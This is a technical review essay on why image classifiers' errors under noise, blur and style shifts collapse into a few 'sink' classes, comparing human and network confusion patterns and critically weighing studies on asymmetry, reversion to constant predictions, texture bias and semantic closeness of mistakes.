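Response entropy does not show which classes the errors came from. Caglar, Mediano and Lin (2026), in *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry*, reanalysed the 2018 data to find out how often confusion between two classes runs mostly in one direction. Let $C_{ij}$ be the share of images of class $i$ that receive label $j$. For $K$ classes, breadth is the share of class pairs whose two error rates differ:

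$$\text{breadth} = \frac{\text{number of pairs with } |C_{ij}-C_{ji}| > \varepsilon}{K(K-1)/2}$$

The threshold $\varepsilon$ is $10^{-12}$, so in practice any difference counts. Strength is the average of $|C_{ij}-C_{ji}|$ over the pairs that differ.

The invented confusion matrices from the first section show how the two measures work. Four classes make six pairs. Network A's error rates differ in all six pairs, but only by 0.03 on average, so its breadth is 1 and its strength is 0.03. Network B's error rates differ in four pairs, with large differences in the three that involve "bottle", so its breadth is 0.67 and its strength is 0.22.

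A similar contrast appears in the real data. Each result below is an average over blocks, where a block is one distortion level for one network or for the human group.

| | People | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth | 0.712 | 0.535 |
| Strength | 0.042 | 0.141 |
| Categories that receive more errors than chance predicts | 6.07 | 4.95 |
| Share of errors on the three largest receivers | 41% | 63% |

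People's confusions were slightly one-sided for many pairs of categories, while the networks' were strongly one-sided for fewer pairs. About three-quarters of the network results come from a broad group of networks trained on distorted images. The three standard networks had a lower breadth, between 0.446 and 0.457.

The errors fell into several sink classes, which changed with the distortion. Many of ResNet-152's errors were "dog" under one kind of eidolon distortion, and "bottle", "chair" or "clock" when a filter left only fine detail. Under uniform noise, the main sinks in a representative confusion matrix from Caglar and colleagues are "dog" and "keyboard", not "bottle". The sinks may also change with the noise level.

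Surprisingly, people's errors favoured the same category more consistently across distortions than the networks' errors did. On a scale where 1 means that the same category always receives the most errors, people scored 0.73 and the networks scored between 0.21 and 0.46. People's preference was mild, however, while the networks' preferences were strong.

#### How secure is the difference?

Breadth depends heavily on the number of trials. With few images per category, many pairs have no errors in either direction, so their rates are equal at zero. When Caglar and colleagues reduced the pooled human data to the number of trials one observer completed, breadth fell from 0.712 to about 0.33, below the network average. The breadth gap is therefore reliable only when people and networks have similar numbers of trials.

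Caglar and colleagues report strengths between 0.024 and 0.043 for individual observers, compared with 0.121 to 0.154 for the standard networks and the broad distortion-trained group. This difference is less secure than it looks, because in most of these experiments an observer saw only ten images per category at each level. Apart from small effects of missed responses, an observer's error rates are therefore multiples of 0.1 and cannot differ by 0.03.

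The individual figures may instead be averages over all pairs, including those with no difference. If so, the network average would be about 0.075 (0.535 × 0.141), and the networks' errors would still be more one-sided than any observer's, but by a smaller margin.

Accuracy does not explain the difference between people and the standard networks. The networks averaged 50% to 52% accuracy across the experiments and people averaged 56%, but this gap was not statistically significant.

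#### The effect of robustness training

Caglar and colleagues also examined networks specialised in one distortion or trained on a mixture. Their strengths were 0.030 and 0.025, and their breadths 0.503 and 0.583, respectively, all below the human values. This training made the confusions less one-sided but did not spread them over as many pairs as in humans.

Part of the fall in strength comes from higher accuracy. The specialised and mixture-trained networks were right 79% and 78% of the time, so they made about half as many errors as people did, which leaves less room for large differences. The share of errors that go to the largest sink isn't limited by the error rate in this way. It was about 15% for both kinds of robust network, 18% for people and 41% to 45% for the standard networks.

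The broad distortion-trained group did much worse, with an accuracy of 48% and 38% of its errors going to its largest sink. Caglar and colleagues describe the specialised networks as tested on every distortion, but their 79% accuracy seems too high for that, given how badly such networks did on unfamiliar noise in the 2018 experiments. Most of the specialised networks' scores probably come from the distortion each had trained on. If so, training spread errors across more classes under familiar distortions, but sinks largely persisted under unfamiliar ones.

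### Concentration with a thousand classes

With 1,000 classes, there are 499,500 pairs and far too few errors to measure breadth. For ImageNet-C, Caglar and colleagues therefore counted effective targets. They took the wrong labels given to images of one true class, calculated the entropy $H$ of their distribution in natural logarithms, and converted it to

$$n = e^H$$

A class whose errors are split evenly among five wrong labels has five effective targets. A network's score is the average of $n$ over all 1,000 classes.

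They tested a ResNet-50, a vision transformer (ViT-B/16) and ConvNeXt-V2, a newer convolutional network, on Gaussian noise, defocus blur and reduced contrast at levels 3 and 5. Eleven of the 18 combinations produced at least 20 errors per class. In these, the errors had about 4 to 24 effective targets, compared with about 46 in simulated matrices whose errors were spread widely. The table gives some of the results.

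| Network | Corruption | Level | Errors per class | Effective targets | Share of a class's errors on its top target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Gaussian noise | 3 | 25.1 | 16.1 | 18% |
| ResNet-50 | Gaussian noise | 5 | 42.0 | 24.3 | 13% |
| ResNet-50 | Defocus blur | 3 | 33.2 | 19.6 | 17% |
| ResNet-50 | Defocus blur | 5 | 43.8 | 24.1 | 15% |
| ResNet-50 | Contrast | 5 | 21.2 | 12.7 | 22% |
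| ViT-B/16 | Gaussian noise | 5 | 24.1 | 15.7 | 18% |
| ViT-B/16 | Contrast | 5 | 24.1 | 4.3 | 58% |

The reference value of 46 makes the errors look more concentrated than they are. A class with 24 errors can have at most 24 effective targets, because each error falls on one label. Caglar and colleagues say the simulated matrices match the real ones in errors per class, but the reference stays near 46 even where the real network made only 21 errors per class, so the simulated matrices seem to contain more errors.

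A simple alternative baseline assumes that each error lands on a random wrong class. This would give ResNet-50 about 41 effective targets under level 5 noise, compared with the observed 24, and the vision transformer about 24 under noise, compared with 16. The errors are still concentrated, though much less than a comparison with 46 suggests. The exception is the transformer under reduced contrast, which had only 4.3 effective targets, compared with about 24 for random errors.

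ResNet-50's count also rose from level 3 to level 5 for both noise and blur, mainly because there were more errors to spread. These figures show no clear sign of collapse between those levels.

Effective targets are counted separately for each true class, so a low number does not mean that all classes share a sink. If misclassified huskies were always labeled malamutes and misclassified buses were always labeled streetcars, each class would have one target, but they would have no sink in common. Caglar and colleagues conclude that ImageNet-C errors have no shared set of sinks. They took the 50 labels that received the most errors and the 50 true classes that supplied them, and found that this block of the confusion matrix contained only about 3.5% of all errors.

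That test is too weak to support the conclusion. Even if a network gave every test image the same label, a block with 50 of the 1,000 true classes would contain only about 5% of the errors, or somewhat more if those classes had unusually many. Counting the errors each label receives from all 1,000 classes would be a much better test, and would also show whether the transformer assigns most low-contrast images to the same class.

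### Newer models

Caglar and colleagues repeated the 16-category comparison with 15 newer models from a later collection of human and machine answers. The models included vision transformers, CLIP, networks trained without labels, and networks trained to rely less on texture. Each distortion level had few trials, so they pooled all levels of each distortion.

People had a breadth of 0.923 and a strength of 0.022. The model families ranged from 0.451 to 0.720 in breadth and from 0.050 to 0.090 in strength. CLIP and six other models that rank highly on another measure of similarity to people averaged a breadth of only 0.495.

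Models had about 77 trials per category and people had 308. Breadth rises with the number of trials, so this imbalance favours people. It also affects strength, because the smallest measurable difference is about 0.013 with 77 trials and 0.003 with 308.

Caglar and colleagues also used a measure of overall asymmetry that they consider less sensitive to sparse data:

$$A = \frac{\lVert C_0 - C_0^\top \rVert}{\lVert C_0 \rVert}$$

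Here $C_0$ is the confusion matrix without its correct answers, $C_0^\top$ is that matrix with its rows and columns swapped, and the double bars mean the square root of the sum of squared entries. $A$ is 0 when every confusion is equally common in both directions, and $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ when each confused pair of classes has errors in only one direction.

Sparse data also push this measure up. If a network makes so few errors that no pair of categories has errors in both directions, $A$ is 1.41 even if the network's underlying tendencies are symmetric. The newer model families scored between 1.22 and 1.33, and people scored 0.88. Subsampling the human data to 77 trials per category would show how much of that gap comes from sparse data. Without that comparison, the evidence that newer models share the older networks' asymmetry is suggestive at best.

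### Does the pattern of errors predict how performance degrades?

Caglar and colleagues wanted to know whether systems with concentrated errors also lose information more abruptly as conditions worsen. They used rate-distortion theory, which describes how much information a system must keep to hold its errors below a given cost. They first inferred a cost $\rho(x,y)$ for answering $y$ when the true class is $x$, and then calculated the answer probabilities of an efficient system with those costs:

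$$q_\lambda(y \mid x) \propto p(y)\, e^{-\lambda \rho(x,y)}$$

When $\lambda$ is near zero, the answers hardly depend on the image, and when it is large, high-cost mistakes become rare. Varying $\lambda$ traces a curve of retained information against average cost. Three measures summarise this curve: its slope, the unevenness of its slope, and the area under it. A larger area means the system keeps more information at each tolerated level of cost.

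In the raw data, more asymmetric networks tended to have a smaller area. The rank correlations were about −0.4 for the three standard networks and −0.73 for the broad distortion-trained group. Caglar and colleagues emphasise that most of these correlations disappeared after accounting for accuracy. For the distortion-trained group, a correlation with area remained but became positive.

Their stronger claim comes from simulations in which they controlled how the asymmetry was distributed. In all 15 settings, after adjustment for accuracy, weak asymmetry across many pairs increased the area and concentrated asymmetry reduced it. Such a relationship is therefore mathematically possible, but the simulations don't show that it explains how real networks degrade.

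The fitting method also makes the idea hard to test on real networks. When the simulated costs favoured a few sink classes, the method did not recover their direction, and the correlation with the true values was about zero. The costs inferred for a real network with strong sinks are therefore unreliable. Breadth and strength do not have this problem because they are calculated directly from the confusion matrix.

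### Distortions matched by difficulty for people

The levels of different distortions are not comparable, so studies of people and machines often mix easy images with nearly impossible ones. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) placed distortions on a common scale by how much they reduced human accuracy. They used 14 sets of images from the same later collection, with four people per condition.

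The scale uses the logit of accuracy, $\ln\frac{a}{1-a}$, which spreads out values near 100%. The score of a condition is

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar l_d - \bar l_{u}}{s_{u}}$$

where $\bar l_d$ is the average logit on the distorted images, $\bar l_u$ is the average on undistorted ones and $s_u$ is the standard deviation on undistorted ones. The undistorted average was 2.14, an accuracy of about 89%, and the standard deviation was 0.28. A distortion that lowers human accuracy to 50% has a logit of 0 and so a score of about −7.6.

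Statistical clustering divided the scores into four groups, which Xu and colleagues call reference, near, far and extreme. In the extreme group, people did no better than chance.

To compare error patterns, Xu and colleagues used class-level error divergence. For each true class, it compares the distribution of wrong answers in two conditions, and it combines the classes in a weighted score. The comparison rests on the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which in its basic form is

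$$JS(P,Q) = \tfrac12 KL(P\,\Vert\,M) + \tfrac12 KL(Q\,\Vert\,M), \qquad M = \tfrac12(P+Q)$$

where $KL$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. If people mistake cats only for dogs in both conditions, the divergence for cats is 0. If they mistake them only for dogs in one condition and only for bears in the other, it reaches its maximum of 1 bit. The two conditions need not use the same images, so a blur can be compared with a noise.

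Human errors were more alike between conditions of similar difficulty than between conditions with the same type of distortion. The standardised difference between pairs within a group and pairs across groups was −0.60 when conditions were grouped by difficulty and −0.16 when they were grouped by distortion type, where a negative value means errors were more similar within groups. So moderate blur and moderate noise tended to produce more similar confusions than weak blur and strong blur.

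This holds mainly for milder distortions. Near conditions clustered tightly, although Xu and colleagues caution that the small number of errors there may partly explain this. Far conditions were more scattered, and some clustered by distortion type. The kind of damage may therefore matter more once an image is hard to recognise.

#### Do people agree with each other, and with machines?

Xu and colleagues also measured agreement on individual images. Error consistency is high when two observers fail on the same images. Misclassification agreement takes only the images that both got wrong and compares their wrong answers. Both correct for chance with Cohen's kappa:

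$$\kappa = \frac{p_{\text{obs}} - p_{\text{exp}}}{1 - p_{\text{exp}}}$$

where $p_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed agreement and $p_{\text{exp}}$ is the agreement expected by chance.

In the near group, people often misclassified the same images and chose the same wrong answer. Xu and colleagues suggest that a mild distortion can hide the correct category while pointing to one particular alternative. Agreement fell in the far group and mostly disappeared in the extreme group.

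Researchers compared 31 models with people and divided each model's agreement with people by the agreement among people. Vision-language models such as CLIP and BLIP were the most consistently similar to people. In the near group, convolutional networks ranked above vision transformers. In the far group, transformers were about level with the vision-language models, and convolutional networks ranked below both. No model agreed with people as much as people agreed with each other.

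Collapse into one class could explain part of the drop for convolutional networks. Suppose a network answers "bottle" on every image that it and a person both get wrong, and the person answers "bottle" on 10% of them. They agree on 10% of these images, exactly the rate expected by chance, so $\kappa$ is 0. The convolutional networks' error consistency was indeed close to zero under far blur and far uniform noise, but Xu and colleagues do not report response entropy, which would show whether the networks' answers had collapsed.

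The ranking does not isolate the effect of architecture. The vision-language models were trained on much larger collections of web images, which may have included blurred and noisy ones. The transformer group also includes EfficientNet, a convolutional network trained on more data than most of the others.

CLIP can be among the models most similar to people here and still have unusually one-sided confusions. Its agreement with people on individual images depends on which images mislead both, while breadth and strength describe totals for whole categories.

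### Are the sink classes related to the true ones?

Concentration and closeness in meaning are separate properties, but a sink can imitate semantic bias, as with the program that labels every image "husky". The 16 categories contain five animals, five vehicles and six household objects. If every wrong answer were equally likely, 29% of errors would stay within the correct group. For a network that always answered "bottle", the figure would be 33%, because five of the 15 categories it got wrong are also household objects. For one that always answered "dog", it would be 27%. This difference comes only from group size, and the shuffled baseline removes it.

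Concentration within each true class can also come from real semantic bias. If a network confuses huskies only with other dogs, its errors on huskies will have few effective targets. The 16 effective targets of ResNet-50 under level 3 noise could be mostly related classes or include several unrelated sinks.

Caglar and colleagues merged the 16 categories into eight broader groups by meaning, which removed all errors within a group. The strength of the remaining asymmetries was 0.16 for networks and 0.048 for people. Many of the networks' strongly one-sided errors therefore crossed group boundaries, so the sinks did not collect only images of closely related categories. This result does not show what share of all errors stayed close in meaning.

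## What decides which classes receive the errors?

A classifier returns the class with the highest logit, so a class becomes a sink when its logit rises relative to the others on many kinds of images. A corruption might add something that the network treats as evidence for that class, or it might weaken the evidence for every class until the network's small built-in biases toward certain classes determine the prediction. These explanations predict different sinks, and the reason is easiest to see in the final layer.

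### Three changes to the feature vector

As before, the logit of class $k$ is $z_k = w_k \cdot h + b_k$, where $h$ is the feature vector, $w_k$ is the weight vector and $b_k$ is the offset. The algebra below illustrates what the final layer would do if a corruption changed $h$ in a simple way, and is not a finding about real corruptions.

Suppose a corruption adds a random disturbance to $h$ that differs from image to image and is equally strong in every direction, with standard deviation $\sigma$. On the clean image, the true class $y$ leads another class $j$ by

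$$m_j = (w_y - w_j)\cdot h + b_y - b_j$$

and the probability that $j$ overtakes $y$ is

$$P_j = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{m_j}{\sigma\,\lVert w_y - w_j\rVert}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. The ratio $m_j / \lVert w_y - w_j\rVert$ is the distance from $h$ to the boundary between the two classes, so the nearest boundary is the easiest to cross.

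Images tend to lie close to the boundary between their own class and a class with a similar weight vector. In a simple example, all weight vectors have length 1, all offsets are zero, and a husky image's feature vector equals the husky weight vector. If the husky weight vector has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the malamute vector and 0 with the bottle vector, the image is 0.32 from the malamute boundary and 0.71 from the bottle boundary. As in the earlier toy calculation with noisy logits, a weak random disturbance therefore mostly produces errors among similar classes and a strong one produces errors of all kinds, but neither creates a sink.

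A displacement that all images share has a different effect. If the corruption moves every feature vector by the same $v$, the logits become

$$z_k = w_k\cdot h + b_k + w_k \cdot v$$

and the last term is a bonus that does not depend on the image. The toy husky from the first section had logits of 3.0 for malamute, 2.5 for husky and 0.5 for bottle. A bonus of 3 for bottle changes the answer to "bottle" with a probability of 51%, and a bonus of 6 raises that probability to 95%. Cats and trucks get the same bonus, so "bottle" gains on every image. Photographs of bottles get it too, which is why accuracy on a sink class can stay high while accuracy on the rest collapses.

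The feature vector can also shrink. If the corruption multiplies $h$ by a factor $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, then $z_k = \alpha\, w_k \cdot h + b_k$, and only the offsets remain as $\alpha$ approaches zero. With three classes and offsets of 0.05, 0 and 0, the probabilities approach

$$\frac{e^{0.05}}{e^{0.05}+1+1} \approx 0.34, \qquad 0.33, \qquad 0.33$$

Low confidence and a sink class can occur together. The network assigns every test image to the first class, so the response entropy over the test set is 0, but each prediction has an entropy of 1.58 bits, almost the maximum for three classes.

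Only extreme shrinkage produces this result. Halving $h$ also halves every $w_k \cdot h$, which leaves their order unchanged. If an image contributes 4 to the logit of the second class and nothing to the others, the classifier predicts the first class only when $\alpha$ falls below $0.05/4$, or about 1%. A small shared displacement that adds 1 to the first class's logit raises this threshold to about 26%. A real corruption could easily both shrink $h$ and displace it, so both explanations can apply at once.

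### Falling back on a constant answer

The best-developed account of shrinking features comes from Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*. They propose that as inputs become less like the training data, a network's output approaches the best answer it could give without looking at the input at all. They define this optimal constant solution as the single output that minimises the average training loss:

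$$f^* = \arg\min_f \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N L(f, y_i)$$

For a classifier trained with the usual cross-entropy loss, the solution is the distribution of the training labels:

$$p^*_k = \frac{\text{training images of class } k}{\text{all training images}}$$

If 70% of the training images showed cats and 30% showed dogs, the constant answer would be 0.7 for cat and 0.3 for dog.

Kang and colleagues trained networks on eight datasets, five times each, and tested them on shifted data. The image tests included CIFAR-10-C, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, and one dataset consisted of product reviews. To measure how unfamiliar a test set was, they trained a simple model to tell its examples from the training examples. Scores ranged from 0.5, when the model could not separate the two, to 1, when it separated them perfectly. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between the networks' predictions and the constant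 answer shrank as the test sets became more unfamiliar.

Kang and colleagues also tested whether unfamiliar inputs just produce smaller outputs, since logits near zero also give nearly equal probabilities. They trained networks to predict a number together with its uncertainty, a task for which the best constant answer has a large uncertainty. The predicted uncertainty grew with the shift, which smaller outputs would not explain.

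Kang and colleagues then looked inside small networks trained on MNIST (a set of handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10. As they rotated the digits or added noise to the photographs, the signal in the later layers weakened, and this weakening increased from layer to layer. This is probably because a trained layer responds strongly to only a few directions in its input. Features of training images lie mostly along those directions, and features of unfamiliar images lie along them less. When the researchers replaced the features at a late layer with zeros, the remaining constants in the network produced an output close to $p^*$. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet showed the same trends on sketches and artistic renditions.

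Adversarial changes to MNIST digits were an exception. They made the features larger and moved the predictions away from the constant answer, possibly because an attack searches for changes to which the network's weights respond strongly. Another exception was a network that estimated people's ages from photographs. It fell back on the constant answer under blur, but not under impulse noise, which turns scattered pixels into specks. With more specks, its features grew and its age estimates rose. Kang and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to associate uneven texture with wrinkles, and therefore with older faces.

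An experiment by Kang and colleagues shows how a constant prediction can determine a network's answer. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 to predict the reward for each possible action: 1 for naming the right class, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Naming any class without seeing the image has an expected reward of $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times (-4) = -3.5$, so the best constant prediction favours abstaining. As noise increased, the network abstained more often, which means the reward scheme had in effect made "abstain" the sink.

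For an ordinary classifier trained on equally common classes, the best constant prediction gives every class the same probability, so any preference must come from small departures from equality. Kang and colleagues measured the distance between this prediction and the classifier's full set of probabilities. That distance can be close to zero whichever class is slightly ahead. In their theory for a simplified two-class network, the final offset also depends on the labels of the training examples nearest the boundary. These are the hardest examples, and their mix of classes may differ from that of the training set as a whole.

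### Sink classes in CIFAR-10-C

CIFAR-10 has the same number of training images in every class, so it is a good test of whether training frequencies determine which class receives the errors. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (Benz, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) tested a ResNet-56 on several corruptions from CIFAR-10-C. Gaussian noise reduced the network's accuracy from 93.7% to 41.6%. Accuracy was much higher on "class 7" than on the other classes, and the network gave that label to many images from other classes.

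Class 7 in Benz and colleagues' results is evidently the frog, although they do not name it. They number cat as 4 and dog as 6, and they refer to a class 10 among the ten MNIST digits, so they seem to count from one. The usual CIFAR-10 list counts from zero, with cat as 3, dog as 5, frog as 6 and horse as 7. The high accuracy on frogs is not evidence that the network recognised them well through noise, because a network that answers "frog" too often will get most frogs right.

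Six years later, a study with different networks found errors collecting in the same class. Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026), in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, had classifiers label corrupted data to produce realistic labelling errors for testing training methods. For CIFAR-10, they used two convolutional networks, a vision transformer and CLIP, and applied 15 corruptions at severity levels 1, 3 and 5. Strong noise often increased the share of "frog" labels, while blur frequently increased the share of "cat" labels. Changes in brightness had little effect on the distribution of labels, but pixelation shifted it strongly towards a few classes.

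Islam and colleagues conclude that the type of corruption determines which classes receive the errors, while its level determines how many errors occur. Which classes receive the errors also depends on the dataset. A change in brightness that had little effect on CIFAR-10 shifted predictions on MNIST towards the digit 8, as impulse noise did, whereas rotation shifted them towards 2.

A change from "frog" to "cat" is hard to explain by reversion to a network's constants alone, because the constants do not depend on the image and would produce the same sink under noise and blur. The same argument applies to ResNet-152, whose favoured classes also changed with the distortion. The CIFAR-10 evidence is slightly weaker because Islam and colleagues combined the predictions of four models, and one model might have supplied most of the "frog" predictions and another most of the "cat" predictions.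 This would be easy to check, since their benchmark stores each model's predictions separately.

Class frequencies may matter more when the training data are unbalanced. Islam and colleagues also tested five models on Adult, a table of census records in which one class is more common than the other. Deleting values often pushed the predictions towards the common class, as expected from reversion, but multiplying the numbers by 10, 100 or 1,000 could push them the other way. Two of the five models were ensembles of decision trees, which have no layers of features that could shrink, so reversion to the common class is not unique to neural networks.

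Another of their measurements tracks how much predictions vary between images of the same class. For many corruptions of CIFAR-10, this variation rose at the lower severities, then levelled off or fell at the highest. A random disturbance would keep making predictions more varied as it grew stronger. A fall at high severity fits a shared displacement or shrinking features better, because both eventually make the classifier give very different images the same label.

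### When the degradation looks like a class

Another explanation for a sink is that the corruption makes images look like that class. In one example from Islam and colleagues, a bird under increasing Gaussian noise starts to look like a frog sitting in vegetation. In another, a dog loses the details of its fur and snout as contrast falls, and the remaining dark shape could pass for a black cat. Noise also fills the gaps in a handwritten 5 until it looks like an 8. These are interpretations of single images, but they would explain why the sink changes with both the corruption and the dataset. The age estimates that rose with impulse noise also fit this explanation.

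The clearest cases come from changes of style. In *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning*, Rusak, Schneider and colleagues (2021) tested a standard ResNet-50 on DomainNet, a collection of pictures in six styles, using only the 164 categories that match ImageNet classes. They looked at the labels the network gave most often in each style. It tended to label clipart and paintings "comic book", infographics "website" and sketches "envelope". The researchers describe this as predicting the style instead of the object. They found no systematic errors on ordinary photographs.

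Some of these wrong labels are reasonable in a sense, because an infographic does look like a web page and the network has no label for "an infographic about a bicycle". Its class list includes a few kinds of printed or drawn matter, so it can assign pictures in an unfamiliar style to those classes whatever they show. "Comic book" and "web site" were also among the wrong labels for web pictures of Egyptian cats, some of which were drawings.

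Rusak and colleagues also counted how often the network gave a label that matched none of the 164 categories (presumably true of "comic book" and "envelope"). The last column of the table, calculated from their figures, gives the share of errors with such labels.

| Style | Error rate | Labels outside the tested categories | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 40.1% | 27.6% | 69% |
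| Paintings | 65.1% | 42.4% | 65% |
| Clipart | 76.0% | 59.0% | 78% |
| Sketches | 82.0% | 47.9% | 58% |
| Infographics | 89.6% | 74.6% | 83% |
| Quick drawings | 99.2% | 76.1% | 77% |

The lists of frequent labels are much better evidence than the figures of over 70% for infographics and quick drawings that style decides which classes receive the errors. The last column shows that even on photographs, 69% of the errors fell outside the tested categories, and the share was lower on sketches. About 54% of ImageNet's classes are outside those categories, so random errors would often land there too. On quick drawings, which are rough doodles, the frequent labels made no obvious sense, so a sink need not resemble the degradation in any way that people can recognise.

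A method that describes errors in words seems to extend this account to corruptions. Kim, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation*, ran a captioning model on the images that a classifier got wrong and extracted the words that came up most often. They then scored each word $a$ by how much better it fits the misclassified images than the correctly classified ones:

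$$s(a) = \text{sim}(a, D_{\text{wrong}}) - \text{sim}(a, D_{\text{correct}})$$

Here $\text{sim}$ is the average CLIP similarity between the word and a set of images. For a ResNet-50 on a mixture of clean ImageNet and ImageNet-C images, the keywords included "snow" for the snow corruption and "window" for frost. Kim and colleagues explain that the frosted images look like scenes behind a window.

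This evidence is weaker than it looks because the keywords come from captions, not from the classifier's predictions. The ResNet-50 may have labelled the frosted images as dogs or bottles. Corrupted images also make up a large part of the misclassified group, so any word that describes the corruption will tend to score well. Kim and colleagues have stronger evidence from clean photographs, where the keyword "flower" marked images of ants that the classifier had labelled "bee". Counting the predicted labels for the frosted images would show how many received labels such as "window screen" and "window shade", both ImageNet classes.

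### Does texture decide?

Noise and blur change the fine detail of an image much more than its outlines. If networks rely mainly on texture, a corruption could make them assign almost any object to the class whose texture the corruption resembles. A 2019 experiment by Geirhos and colleagues seemed to support this. They used neural style transfer to combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as an airplane with the texture of a clock. People mostly identified the images by shape, while convolutional networks trained on ImageNet mostly classified them by texture.

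*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) disputes that interpretation for three reasons. The "texture" in the test images also included colour and pieces of outline. It covered the background as well as the object, so it had a larger area than the shape. And the human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have steered them towards shape.

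Burgert and colleagues removed one kind of information at a time from images and measured how much accuracy remained. They chose 50 clear photographs for each of 16 categories and tested several networks and 20 people. To reduce texture, they used a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps edges. Cutting the image into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffling the pieces destroyed the overall shape, and a 6-by-6 grid also destroyed the shape of parts, such as an ear or a wheel. A standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its original accuracy under the smoothing filter and 83% with the 3-by-3 grid. With the 6-by-6 grid it kept only 28%, compared with 76% for people. A ResNet-50 trained with a more modern recipe kept 62%, so the weakness is not inherent to the architecture.

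Texture may matter more than the 80% figure suggests. On the measures that Burgert and colleagues used to check their filters, smoothing with nearly the same settings left about half of the texture, whereas the 6-by-6 grid left less than a fifth of the shape. The grid also creates new edges where the pieces meet, and these alone may confuse a network. Even so, the drop to 28% is so large that the standard network must depend heavily on the shape of parts.

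The two experiments complement each other. The smoothing and shuffling tests remove evidence for the right class and measure how often the network still predicts it, while the 2019 test adds evidence for a wrong class and measures whether the network predicts that class instead. Blur mostly removes evidence, while noise removes some and also adds a pattern. A network could depend on part shapes for its correct answers and still label noisy images "frog" because their speckled surface resembles photographs of frogs. Burgert and colleagues report accuracy but not which wrong labels the network gave, so their results do not count against this explanation of the sinks.

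Training a network to rely less on texture helps when the style of images changes. Rusak and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 trained on images with altered textures, a method from the 2019 study. Its error rate was 77.0% on sketches and 71.3% on clipart, both about five percentage points lower than the standard network's. On photographs, the two networks had nearly the same error rate. The researchers analysed frequent labels only for the standard network, so it is unclear whether the retrained one predicted "envelope" and "comic book" less often.

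### Telling the explanations apart

Three measurements would help distinguish the explanations: the network's confidence in its wrong answers, the length of the feature vector, and whether the sink changes with the corruption. The table shows what each explanation predicts if it alone is true.

| Explanation | Confidence | Feature length | Sink under another corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random disturbance | Low for errors that only just cross a boundary | Tends to grow slightly | No sink |
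| Degradation resembles a class | Can be high | Need not fall | Changes with what the degradation resembles |
| Reversion to a constant | Falls towards the training share of the class | Falls | Stays the same |

In the 2018 experiments, the networks' confidence rose again at some of the higher levels of uniform noise. This is some evidence against reversion, under which confidence should keep falling toward a probability of about 0.001 for each of a thousand classes. Low confidence would be harder to interpret, because shrinking features and a small shared displacement can together lower confidence while the sink still changes with the corruption.

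ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C allow a more direct test, since every corrupted image has a clean original. The shared displacement is the average change in the feature vector:

$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \left(h_i^{\text{corrupted}} - h_i^{\text{clean}}\right)$$

If a degradation pushes all images towards one class, that class should have one of the largest values of $w_k \cdot v$, and subtracting $v$ from the corrupted features should remove most of the sink. Shrinkage also changes the average, so a researcher would need to compare this prediction with the class that the network's constants favour. Setting the features at a late layer to zero, as Kang and colleagues did, would reveal that class.

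Existing experiments include a rough version of the subtraction. Many networks use batch normalisation, which subtracts a stored training average from each feature and divides by a stored standard deviation. Recomputing these values on the shifted images removes much of any displacement or shrinkage that the images share. Rusak and colleagues report that this cut one network's error rate on CIFAR-10-C from 25.8% to 18.7% on average, and from 55.7% to 28.0% under Gaussian noise, although the error rate rose on five of the 15 corruptions. Much of the damage from Gaussian noise therefore seems to be common to all images. The result does not show whether this common part is displacement or shrinkage, or whether removing it also removed the frog labels.

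On infographics, the same correction lowered the ResNet-50's error rate only from 89.6% to 88.2%. Infographics often have text and charts around the object, and adjusting the averages can't remove them from the image.

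## Does the closeness of mistakes predict accuracy on shifted images?

Models whose mistakes on ordinary ImageNet photographs are closer in meaning to the right answer tend to be more accurate on sketches, unusual viewpoints and other shifted images. When networks trained on class labels are compared together with models trained on captions, the closeness of mistakes predicts accuracy on shifted images much better than ImageNet accuracy does. Within either group, the two predict it about equally well. Nearly all of this evidence comes from one 2024 study, LCA-on-the-Line by Shi and colleagues, and no one appears to have published a direct replication or critique.

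### Long necks and grass

Photographs of ostriches usually show a long neck, long legs and grass, and a network can learn to recognise ostriches from any of these. A painting of an ostrich still has the neck and legs but may not have grass. Shi and colleagues call features like the neck transferable and features like the grass confounding.

They hypothesize that a network's errors depend on which features it uses. Ostriches share long necks and legs with cranes and flamingos, which WordNet places close to them. They also appear on grass, as do lions and jaguars, which WordNet places much further away. A network that relies on necks should therefore mistake ostriches for other birds, which gives it a lower LCA distance on ordinary photographs. It should also be more accurate on shifted ones.

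This argument holds only if confounding features are shared mainly by unrelated classes, which isn't true of every background. Ducks, pelicans and gulls all appear on water, so a network that relied on water could mistake one water bird for another and still get a low LCA distance.

In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) tested how models classify backgrounds alone. They cut the objects out of ImageNet photographs, filled the holes with an inpainting program, and ran 35 models on the 1,137 resulting scenes. Six representative models still predicted the missing object's class 13.3% of the time on average. Across all 35, wrong answers fell among the 25 classes nearest to the missing object's class 8.9 times as often as in a shuffled baseline.

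That counts against the idea that backgrounds lead to distant errors, though not decisively. Bersch and colleagues measured closeness with the final-layer weights of ten ImageNet classifiers. Those weights may place classes with similar backgrounds near each other, so a lion could count as a neighbour of an ostrich. Rescoring the same errors with WordNet would give a much clearer answer.

### A simulated example

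Shi and colleagues illustrate the hypothesis with four invented classes. The hierarchy pairs class 1 with class 2 and class 3 with class 4. Each example consists of three numbers drawn from normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1 and the following means:

| Class | Transferable feature | Confounding feature | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 17 | 0 |
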